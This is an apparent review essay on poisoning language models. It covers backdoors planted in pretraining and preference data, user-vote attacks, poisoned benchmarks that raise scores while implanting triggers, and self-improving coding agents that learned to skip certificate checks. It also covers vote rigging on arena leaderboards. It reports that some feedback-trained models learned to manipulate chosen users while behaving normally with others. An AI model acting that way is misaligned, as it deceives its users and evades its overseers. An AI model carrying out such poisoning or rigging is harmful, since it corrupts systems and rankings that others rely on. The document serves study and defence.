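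Souly and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining. Those that made a model produce gibberish lasted through both instruction tuning and direct preference optimization, while those that made it give harmful answers mostly did not. The same year, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, which seems to contradict the finding that larger models lose more of a planted opinion.

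The experiments differ in what they planted and when. Hubinger and colleagues put backdoors, each with a trigger, into models that had already finished pretraining. A triggered behaviour may survive later training because ordinary examples never activate it, so the training doesn't correct it. An opinion about Citroën has no trigger to protect it in this way, though that alone doesn't explain why larger models would lose more of it. A fair comparison would require planting both kinds of poison in the same models and giving them the same post-training.

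### How a corrupted preference reaches a model

Poison in preference data enters later in development, when less training remains to wash it out. In the usual method, it has to pass through two stages, starting with the reward model. For two answers, A and B, that model assigns scores r(A) and r(B), which imply a probability that a person would choose A:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

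The Bradley–Terry formula behind arena rankings converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other. If a safe answer scores two points more than a harmful one, the predicted probability of choosing it is 88%. Training then adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices, with larger adjustments when the prediction was further off. A correct record of someone choosing the safe answer pushes the scores apart with a weight of 0.12. If the record is reversed, so that it shows the harmful answer as the choice, it pushes the scores together with a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

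Honest records normally outnumber the reversed ones, which limits the damage. But if every reversed record contains a trigger, the reward model can learn to fit both groups by scoring the harmful answer higher only when the trigger is present.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. The attacker has no control over these answers or their scores. For the language model to learn the backdoor, prompts containing the trigger must appear in this stage too, and the language model must sometimes answer them the way the attacker wants, so that the corrupted reward model has such answers to reward.

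Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that the first stage was easy to corrupt and the second much harder. They took public preference data from Anthropic, added a trigger to some of the conversations and marked the harmful answer in each as the preferred one. They aimed to create a universal backdoor that would make the finished model answer any harmful request containing the trigger.

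Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to corrupt a reward model with seven billion parameters. On prompts with the trigger, it scored the safe answer higher only 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a developer checking only that figure would have missed the attack. But the backdoor appeared in the final language model only when about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, was poisoned. The threshold was similar for models with seven and 13 billion parameters.

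Rando and Tramèr called this training "surprisingly robust" and thought that poisoning 5% of the data was probably impractical. They suggested that poison has less effect because the method must already work with human judges who often disagree. A narrower attack, which planted a backdoor only for requests about murder, required 3%, but the backdoor worked poorly on other topics. Poisoning 3% was also enough when the language model was trained for two passes over the data instead of one.

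The second pass gave the model more exposure to poison than a single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, but training again on the same examples may have less effect than training on new ones. A better test would keep the poisoned comparisons fixed and add clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with fine-tuning examples.

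### Promoting a product through preference data

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, had more success with a less ambitious attack. Without using a trigger, they tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative way. They ran 24 versions of the experiment, one for each combination of six subjects, two attitudes and two datasets.

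One dataset was another part of Anthropic's public preference data. The other, Stanford Human Preferences, derives its comparisons from the up- and downvotes on Reddit answers, so someone who manipulated those votes could in principle influence it. Baumgärtner and colleagues added finished comparisons to both datasets and did not test vote manipulation. They added 2,000 comparisons to Anthropic's dataset (4.6% of its original size) and 3,500 to Stanford's (1%).

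They used a training method called best-of-N. The language model writes 32 answers to each question, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer trains the language model on those picks, then repeats the process. This method can amplify even a fairly rare behaviour. If 5% of a model's answers praise a product, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. If the reward model consistently scores praise higher, most of the next round's training data would then contain it.

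After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded, meaning that mentions of the subject were increasing and at least 10% of the top-ranked answers mentioned it with the intended attitude. In ten of the 12 positive attacks, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers did so. Anyone using the model would notice this, so a real attacker would probably want something subtler. Negative attacks were harder, and in five of them no more than 3% of answers had the intended content.

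The poisoned reward models again did as well as clean ones on ordinary comparisons. The planted answers were very similar to genuine ones, which would make them hard to find in a dataset. But the attack was strongest when the poison was in both the reward model's training data and the examples used for the language model's first fine-tuning. A clean reward model seldom selected the promotional answers until they had become common, so using separate data sources for the two stages may weaken the attack.

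The two experiments don't establish a single threshold for preference poisoning. Rando and Tramèr had to override a model's safety training for any harmful request, while Baumgärtner and colleagues only had to make a model mention a name. They also used different models and different forms of reinforcement learning. The successful attacks were closer in absolute numbers, at about 2,000 to 3,500 poisoned comparisons, but that may be a coincidence.

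### Training without a reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimization instead. A corrupted record then directly raises the language model's probability of giving the bad answer relative to the good one. Because the model trains on the attacker's text itself, without a second stage in which it would have to generate that text independently, the robustness that Rando and Tramèr observed may not carry over. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Tingchen Fu and colleagues, includes this method, and Souly and colleagues cite it as further evidence that such attacks are feasible.

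More recent work has made the triggers harder to spot. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used direct preference optimization to plant a backdoor triggered by a type of message instead of a fixed word. The model gives harmful answers when a violent request comes with an expression of anger, and otherwise behaves normally. The researchers generated more than 5,000 angry expressions with GPT-4.1, chose a representative selection for the poison and tested the model on expressions it had never seen. The backdoor generalized to these much better than backdoors based on fixed phrases did.

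That weakens the common precaution of searching a dataset for a strange word that keeps appearing beside harmful answers, because angry messages are normal in real conversations. An angry user with violent intentions could also set off such a backdoor and get harmful advice from the model without knowing the backdoor exists or having any connection to the attacker.

### Feedback from a product's users

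In these experiments, the attacker is an annotator or someone who can edit a dataset. Developers also collect votes from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users normally can't write the answers they vote on, which seems to limit what they could plant in the training data.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes a way around that limit. A user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement or insecure code, then votes for that answer. If the developer trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to produce similar material for all users. In one example, the user invents an animal called a "wag" and gets the model to treat it as real. The attack also worked for false news and insecure code, and the user needed only prompts and votes to influence the training data.

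How well this would work on a commercial chatbot depends on how the company selects and weighs its feedback, and companies publish little about that. A developer that discards most votes, or compares them across many users, would be harder to influence. Each company also gathers feedback through its own product, so an attacker would need a separate campaign against each one, unless a company releases or sells its feedback or the same group of users votes on several products.

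Feedback can also corrupt a model without an attacker. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained to win users' approval in simulated conversations learned harmful ways of getting it. Some picked out particular users to manipulate and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. Safeguards sometimes helped, but they could also make the manipulation subtler. Such behaviour is therefore not proof that somebody poisoned the votes. Because the incentive comes from the training method, several developers who used it could independently end up with similar problems.

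### Coding agents

A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands, so poison can change what it does as well as what it writes. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, report for Microsoft that poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such agents to carry out malicious actions. These include remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

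The software company ServiceNow tested a similar danger in agents more generally. One of the three attacks in ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* paired a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in a fine-tuning dataset. An attacker could contribute such examples to an open dataset that developers trust. This is closer to a shared-signal attack than poisoning one company's private data, because everyone who downloads the dataset gets the same examples.

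The figure of 250 documents may not apply here, because it is for a very simple behaviour, writing gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as a harmful action that an agent takes only in certain situations, take more poisoned documents to implant.

### The missing comparison between developers

None of these studies gave the same poisoned dataset to several independent developers and followed it through their full pipelines. The 72 models in Souly and colleagues' study came from one team, which used the same kind of data and training procedure for all of them. The study therefore compares models of different sizes from one developer and doesn't show how the results would vary between developers.

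The experiment that comes closest to poisoning several developers' models used similar data to plant the same backdoor in finished models from Meta (Llama) and OpenAI (GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples, possibly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses different settings. A dose near the threshold could have affected Llama but not GPT-3.5. However, the poison never went through either company's data filters, and neither company trained the models further afterwards.

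A full test would add the poison before filtering, then let each developer choose its own data mixture and do its own post-training. Each developer would need to train a matching clean model to separate the effect of the poison from mistakes the models would share anyway. Repeating the test with several doses of poison would show whether even a light attack makes the models fail together or only a heavy one does.

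Running such an experiment with frontier models would be very expensive and would require rival companies to cooperate, but a university could run a small version. Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb have published filters that anyone can run, and Graf and colleagues pretrained their largest model in only about nine hours on four computing nodes.

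## Experiments with poisoned benchmarks

Corrupting a benchmark can affect the models themselves as well as their scores, because developers also train on benchmark material. Many benchmarks come with a training split, a set of practice questions published alongside the test. Third parties also make datasets meant to raise the score on a particular benchmark. Some developers train on the test questions, or on new questions derived from them, either by accident or to climb the rankings.

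Benchmark material can reach several companies' models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 tried to extract the benchmark's contents from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three reproduced either the official solution or exact details of the problem text. However, the tasks come from public code repositories, so the models may have learned them there. An attacker's change to the benchmark alone might not have reached the models.

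Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by looking for matching text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for problems that were equivalent to test questions but worded differently. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder test. No single standard method removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. Many are probably exercises that people wrote independently, such as flattening a nested list, so they don't show that the benchmarks leaked. But these methods would have just as much trouble catching rewritten test questions.

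Training a model on equivalents of benchmark questions can also raise its score. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half. Its accuracy did not rise on a related benchmark, although it scored close to chance on that one.

### Poison that raises a score

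Most backdoors leave a model's ordinary performance unchanged, so they give nobody a reason to use the poisoned data. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, designed attacks that supply a reason. They counted an attack, which they called BenchDoor, as successful only if it met two conditions:

1. Training on the poisoned data raises the model's benchmark score above the developer's baseline.
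2. The trained model has a high attack success rate on triggered inputs that the developer never saw.

The experiments covered three tasks, each with its own backdoor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a change in the format of the answer options made the model pick option A. On TweetEval, where the model classifies posts as positive, neutral or negative, it labelled anything about AI as negative. On FalseReject, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the backdoor made the model refuse people who asked about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of an overdose. The poisoned share was 5% for MMLU, 10% for TweetEval and 2% for FalseReject.

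Wu and colleagues ran every task on two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, in five scenarios. Both conditions held in all 30 configurations.

| What the attacker controls | How the developer uses it | Rise in score (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Trains on it and tests on a clean benchmark | 2.3–37.3 | 91.7–100% |
| Test questions | Trains on them directly | 19.4–53.2 | 87.3–100% |
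| Test questions | Trains on versions rewritten by a language model | 19.2–42.8 | 94.3–100% |
| Test questions | Rewrites them, then removes near-copies before training | 17.5–42.1 | 90.3–100% |
| Training data and test questions | Trains on the first and tests on the second | 14.8–46.8 | 82.3–100% |

The first scenario is the most worrying, because the developer does nothing improper and the benchmark is sound. MMLU scores rose by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma, which would look like ordinary progress. By contrast, training directly on the test questions took Qwen from 59% to 99%, a score few people would believe from a model with three billion parameters.

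In that first scenario, the improvement comes from the clean part of the data. Raising the poisoned share reduced that improvement on all three tasks. For MMLU and TweetEval, the baseline was a model with no extra training, so the comparison doesn't show how an unpoisoned version of the same dataset would have done, though it would probably have done slightly better. A developer would therefore have reason to prefer the poisoned data to no extra training, but not to an equally good clean dataset.

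The answer key of a poisoned test counts the attacker's answers as correct. If 5% of the questions have wrong answers in the key, a model that gives the true answer to every question scores 95%, while a backdoored one can score 100%. Before any training, Qwen scored 61.3% on the clean MMLU questions and 58.7% on the poisoned set. A developer who used such a test only to choose between two versions of a model could end up keeping the backdoored one. FalseReject is an exception because helpful answers raise its score and the backdoor produces refusals.

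### Rewriting, filtering and dose

The two rewriting scenarios imitate a common way of making training data, in which a language model turns existing questions into new ones. To remove near-copies, Wu and colleagues discarded any rewritten question that shared too much of its wording, in the same order, with a question in the test. The attack success rate stayed at 90.3% or higher. Because they topped up the dataset after filtering to keep its size and share of poison the same, the experiment doesn't measure how much poison such a filter would remove.

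Whether a trigger survives rewriting depends on the kind of trigger. Wu and colleagues tested three models as rewriters, and all three kept the answer format every time and the topic of AI at least 99.5% of the time. Rewriting removed all of the rare strings of letters and almost all of the invisible characters. Graf and colleagues found much the same with web pages, where rewriting removed gibberish but usually kept opinions.

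Smaller amounts of poison gave less consistent results. With 1% of the TweetEval training data poisoned, or 100 examples, the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. When the poison was in the test questions instead, the backdoor worked less than 8% of the time, even at a 2% poisoning rate. At 2%, the test contained only 50 different poisoned texts, which the developer repeated or reworded to fill out the training set. Wu and colleagues suggest that so few texts covered the topic too narrowly for the model to generalize.

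Two existing filters found almost none of the poison. One flags awkward text, but the poisoned questions were more fluent than the clean ones. The other flags examples that are still hard for a model after it has trained on the data, but the poisoned examples were unusually easy. On two of the three tasks, every poisoned example was easier than every clean one it was compared with, so a filter that flagged unusually easy examples might have caught all the poison in those tasks. However, a developer would need to know to check for easy examples, and an attacker who expected that check could presumably make the poison less uniform.

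The attack was much weaker with direct preference optimization. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference data to try to make two models express a negative view of AI. The attack success rate was 30% for one and 7% for the other. Yet both models had learned to rank the attacker's answer above the alternative in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. A model can learn which of two answers is better without becoming likely to write either. The result makes direct preference optimization look safer than the experiments in the previous section did, at least for this kind of backdoor.

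Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results depended on chance. They also trained the models on the poisoned data last. Later training on clean data weakened several of the backdoors described in the previous section, and it might weaken these too.

### A reason for competitors to choose the same data

Text planted on the web has to get past each developer's filters, but with BenchDoor, developers would choose the poisoned dataset themselves. Competitors who judge data by the same public benchmark would see similar gains and have the same reason to adopt the dataset, so the attacker needn't approach any of them. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned data raised the scores of both Qwen and Gemma in every scenario. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) makes a similar argument about finished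 models, which an attacker could spread by getting them to the top of a trusted ranking.

Still, a higher score doesn't prove that anyone would use the data. Wu and colleagues did not measure adoption, and they note that developers also consider a supplier's reputation, the cost and their own rules. The models that improved started at 54% to 63% on MMLU. Leading models score far higher, so a dataset that helps a small model may not improve them. Developers of small open models probably have the strongest incentive to use such data, and they also rely most on public datasets.

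A method for catching cheats provides some evidence that one poisoned test can affect models from several developers in the same way. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, proposed that benchmark makers plant harmless backdoors in their own tests. The maker adds questions containing one of several trigger phrases and gives each phrase a randomly chosen answer. A model that has trained on the test will tend to give the planted answer when it sees the phrase. A model that hasn't can match only by chance. With eight phrases and ten answer options, its probability of matching exactly k of them is:

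P(k matches) = C(8, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(8−k)

Here C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k phrases from eight. The chance of seven or more matches is about seven in ten million, so a developer could not plausibly attribute them to coincidence.

Cheng and colleagues trained five models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Google on a test prepared this way from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Four learned all eight backdoors and the fifth learned seven, whereas none had matched more than one before training. On a second benchmark, all five learned all eight. An attacker could use the same mechanism for harmful behaviour. However, the experiment trained finished models on the test, all in the same way, whereas real developers would filter and mix their data differently.

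### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A benchmark can also change an AI system without changing its model. Besides its model, a coding agent has instructions, tools and other software, and some experimental agents revise these after seeing their test results. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) examined whether a poisoned benchmark could make such agents write insecure code. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, that secretly reinserts a backdoor whenever someone uses it to build a new compiler.

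Roesner and Kohno's main benchmark had five tasks, all involving fetching data over an encrypted web connection. A program should check the server's certificate, which confirms its identity, because otherwise someone on the network could impersonate the server. In the poisoned version, the test servers had certificates that would fail this check, so only code that skipped the check could pass the tasks. The clean version used valid certificates.

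Three agents improved themselves on one version or the other, then attempted ten new tasks three times each. In these tasks the certificates were valid and nothing called for skipping the check. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions skipped it, with separate figures for repeated runs.

| Agent | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
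| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | – |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

In the successful attacks, agents kept using a workaround from the test in other tasks. Some had written themselves an instruction to skip the check only when necessary, but skipped it every time. They usually did so even when fetching data was a minor part of a larger task, such as installing a software package.

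Roesner and Kohno had to change the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions to get any result from it, which a real attacker couldn't do. The original instructions tell the agent to look for general improvements and avoid ones that suit only a particular kind of task. In early trials, it never built the sort of tool the attack needed, so the researchers replaced those instructions with ones that encouraged reusable code for recurring problems. The agent's designers had wanted to keep it from overfitting to its benchmark, and their instructions seem to have protected it from poisoning as well.

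Even after the change, the attack failed with two of the three models. gpt-oss-120b built an insecure tool in one run but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 built tools that left the check on by default. But the attack succeeded when Sonnet 4.5 ran the other two agents, so a developer can't judge the risk from the model alone.

Most other kinds of insecure code were harder to induce. Of the five that Roesner and Kohno tried first, three failed in preliminary tests. A fourth, which leaked a whole set of records when it received a certain keyword, carried over to new tasks in only one run, where it appeared in 12 of 30 solutions. They used what they had learned to design two more benchmarks, which partly worked on all three agents. One taught the agents to accept data without verifying its digital signature, and between 15 and 43 of 48 solutions had this flaw.

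As a safeguard, the Self-Improving Coding Agent has a committee of three AI reviewers consider every proposed change. The committee let the insecure instructions through. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent wrote that always skipping the check was bad security practice, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording and the instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer told to veto insecure changes. It approved the first insecure change, on the grounds that the test required it, and half of the new solutions were insecure. It rejected the next one, after which all the solutions were safe.

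Removing the poisoned benchmark did not undo the damage. Roesner and Kohno took one affected version of each agent and let it continue improving on other tests. After the clean version of the benchmark, 28 to 30 of 30 solutions were still insecure. The agents could pass the clean tests with or without the certificate check, so restoring it would not have improved their results. A general security benchmark, to which the researchers had added a certificate task, did little better, with 27 to 30 insecure solutions. Only a benchmark designed to penalize this particular flaw worked, and a developer would have had to know what the poison did to write it. It reduced the number of insecure solutions to zero in two agents and to eight in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

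These experiments show that one benchmark can give the same flaw to agents with different designs, though one of the agents, Hyperagents, is a successor to another, the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also show that developers who share a benchmark won't necessarily share the flaw, because the outcome depended on the combination of agent and model. All three agents are research projects, and Roesner and Kohno know of no one using them to write production software. Every task in their benchmark pushed towards the same mistake, and they did not test whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of honest ones would have any effect. Ordinary tools for checking code would easily spot this flaw, although an attacker might find a subtler one.

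### Benchmarks in actual use

No one is publicly known to have poisoned a widely used benchmark to plant a backdoor or teach an agent to write insecure code, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Roesner and Kohno cite a case. An attacker who broke into a site that hosts many benchmarks could alter several at once. Intruders got into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

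The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because even accidental faults in popular benchmarks can go unnoticed for months. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. In some of the broken tasks, the hidden tests enforced requirements that the instructions never mentioned. Roesner and Kohno's poisoned tasks have the same fault, so an auditor might take one for a mistake, though that wouldn't matter much if the auditor removed it anyway. OpenAI's audit combined AI agents with five software engineers per suspect task, and the company says that better models have made such faults easier to find.

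Keeping the test questions private would block the three BenchDoor scenarios in which developers train on them or on rewritten versions, but not the other two, in which the developer trains on a poisoned dataset and needs to see only the resulting score. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. Wu and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with hidden questions. Its maker, Epoch AI, did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after OpenAI had announced its results on it.

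## How many votes it takes to rig a public ranking

Visitors to an arena ranking write the questions and judge the answers themselves, so there is no answer key to corrupt, but people can rig the votes. A high place is worth a lot of money. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Every major laboratory uses it, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and by June its paid evaluation service was earning $100 million a year.

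### From votes to scores

Arena picks the two models for each contest, or battle, at random and reveals their names only after the vote. It then scores all the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that reward models use:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here a and b are the two models' scores, and only the difference between them matters. The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

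Arena publishes scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model won only 58% of its votes against the 20th. That is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place, so a small error in a score can move a model several places.

A model's score also depends on battles in which it took no part. Suppose four models have these results:

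- A beat C by 60 votes to 40.
- B beat D by 61 votes to 39.
- C and D tied at 50 votes each.

A and B have never met. If C and D both have a score of zero, A's score is ln(60/40) = 0.405 and B's is ln(61/39) = 0.447, so B ranks higher. If three visitors then vote for C over D, C's lead becomes ln(53/50) = 0.058, and A's score rises with C's. A is now 0.463 above D and B is still 0.447 above it, so three votes between C and D have moved A past B. In a real arena most models have met many others, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

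### Voting for one model

An attacker who wants to help a model first has to recognise its anonymous answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this fairly easy. They gave 22 models the same questions and trained a simple classifier on the words in the answers. With well-chosen questions, it could tell a target model's answers from the others' with over 95% accuracy. A developer promoting its own model could do this even more easily by logging the model's answers or putting a hidden statistical mark in them.

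The researchers then simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes. Their attacker voted for or against the target whenever the classifier detected it, and otherwise abstained. The table lists votes separately from interactions, which include every question the attacker asked, even when it didn't vote.

| Starting place | Final place | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
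| 2nd | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd | 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st | 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker spends most of the effort waiting for the target model to appear. With 129 models in the ranking, it appears in about one battle in 65. Models near the bottom are easier to move because they have fewer genuine votes. The model in 129th place had 2,443, while the one in fifth place had 47,703.

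Defences can make each interaction more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack like this:

cost = (accounts × price of an account) + (interactions × price of an interaction) + cost of the classifier

Without any defences, the attacker's main expense is the classifier, at about $440. If the site required a login and allowed each account 100 interactions, moving the fifth-placed model to first would take 2,060 accounts. If the site also ignored repeated questions, the attacker would need a new classifier for each question. The researchers put that at about $2.20 per question, or roughly $450,000 for the same attack. A developer that could recognise its own model without a classifier would avoid this expense.

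Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could use the site and a system for detecting malicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. The researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, and the platform worked with them on further defences, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. In the paper, the platform said that as of January 2025 it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, though it may not have noticed every attempt.

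### Voting in every battle

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes nearly all of their battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the other battles too. Because the models' scores are linked, a vote between two other models can also affect the target's ranking. The attacker identifies both models in each battle and casts whichever vote most helps the target.

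In an idealised simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 battles raised the test models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only if the target appeared. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their figures correspond to interactions in the table above. One model in 92nd place gained five or six places even when it never appeared in the attacker's battles. Adding 100,000 genuine votes from other users reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place.

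The researchers also ran a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes. This time the attacker had to use a classifier to guess which model wrote each answer, and it was right about 79% of the time. Four target models rose by an average of five places if the attacker had the past voting records, and by about three if the attacker had only the published scores. Voting only for the target raised it about two places, even when the attacker could recognise it perfectly. Min and colleagues also tested the classifier on answers collected from three models through the live platform, and it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30.

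One defence tested was to discard every vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning according to the existing scores, but the attacker still gained six or seven places. A rule like this would also discard genuine upsets, which are needed to correct mistakes in the ranking. Tests that compare a user's votes with normal voting worked at first, but an attacker could evade most of them by voting honestly about a fifth of the time.

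### Weaknesses known from elections

Some of these problems are much older than language models. Political scientists have long known that the Borda count, a voting method, is easy to manipulate. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes of people with different tastes in effect produces a Borda count.

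Suppose six of ten voters prefer B to A, so B wins by six points to four. A's supporters then add a third candidate, C, which nobody likes better than A. The four who prefer A rank the candidates A, C, B, and the other six rank them B, A, C. A now wins with 14 points (4 × 2 + 6 × 1) to B's 12 (6 × 2), although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues used more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models to test whether arena rankings have the same weaknesses (*Leaderboard Hacking*, 2026). They limited the attacker to about 10,000 added votes or ten added models.

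| Strategy | What the attacker does | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes dishonestly, including in battles without the target | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of another model whose presence helps the target | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks questions that suit the target, then votes honestly | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Enters the copies, then asks the questions | 45 places |

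These are the gains for whichever model was easiest to move. Nomination usually raised a model by one to seven places, and only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined attack. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals moved most easily, since a small rise in score took them past several at once. Many models could gain two or three places with under 2% of the votes.

Strategic prompting would be hard to catch because every vote is honest. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the attacker added battles in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. The platform might notice a surge in Hungarian prompts, but the researchers also achieved gains of up to 14 places by choosing questions by type, such as mathematics or creativity.

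The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has over five million votes, so an attack that took 2,000 votes in this experiment might take 100,000 there. Arena's code and search rankings have only around 100,000 votes each. Huang, Nasr and colleagues needed a far smaller share of the votes because their attacker skipped about 65 battles for every vote and voted only where it would help most.

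Fleisig and colleagues suggest protecting against strategic nomination with the harmonic Borda count. A voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point and so on, so beating weak candidates is worth little. Two Pacific island countries offer a rough comparison. Researchers found that strategic voting and nomination seemed far less effective in Nauru, which has used the harmonic count, than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary one. Partly harmonic weights cut the largest gain from nomination in the arena data from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8. Fully harmonic weights raised the average to 4.4.

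The researchers propose countering strategic prompting by grouping questions by language or topic and giving each group equal weight. A large number of honest votes in one language would then no longer give that language extra weight, but a dishonest vote in a rarely used language would count for more than it does now. They also recommend verified logins and limits on how many battles a user can view without voting.

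### Entering the same model more than once

A developer can also gain by entering copies of its own model. Scores depend partly on luck because they come from a limited number of votes, so each copy is another chance at a high score. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them instead enters five copies, it has five of the 14 entries and a 36% chance of coming first.

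Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from January 1, 2026. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The effect was larger in specialised rankings, such as the one for coding, where voters had compared each pair of models 30 times or fewer. The simulation assumed that every vote followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so this advantage comes from luck alone and shrinks as votes accumulate. The nomination attack above probably relies more on real differences in taste between voters, in which case extra votes would weaken it less.

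To remove the advantage of entering copies, Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. If a developer enters two copies and ranks the first higher, but the first scores 1,500 and the second 1,512, both count as 1,500. The second copy can no longer win by luck, and the platform doesn't need to know that the two models are the same. They proved that under this rule, the most a developer could gain from copies shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve it.

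The rule could also harm an honest developer. If a developer correctly ranks its large model above its small one and the large one has an unlucky run, the small one's score falls too. The developer might therefore lie about the order to protect a small model that could win in its own category. One version of the rule partly addresses this by ignoring the developer's order once there are enough votes to separate two models clearly.

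### How few votes decide first place

Deleting just two votes from a set of 57,477 on Chatbot Arena would have changed which model ranked first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, devised a quick way to find the votes that matter most to a ranking, then checked each result by recalculating the scores without them. Two versions of GPT-4 held first and second place. The second-placed version would have come first without its two losses to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

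An attacker can't delete other people's votes, so this test measures how close the contest was, not how easy it would be to rig. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changed the top team. MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more stable, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute this stability to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also compared only six models, whose scores may have been further apart.

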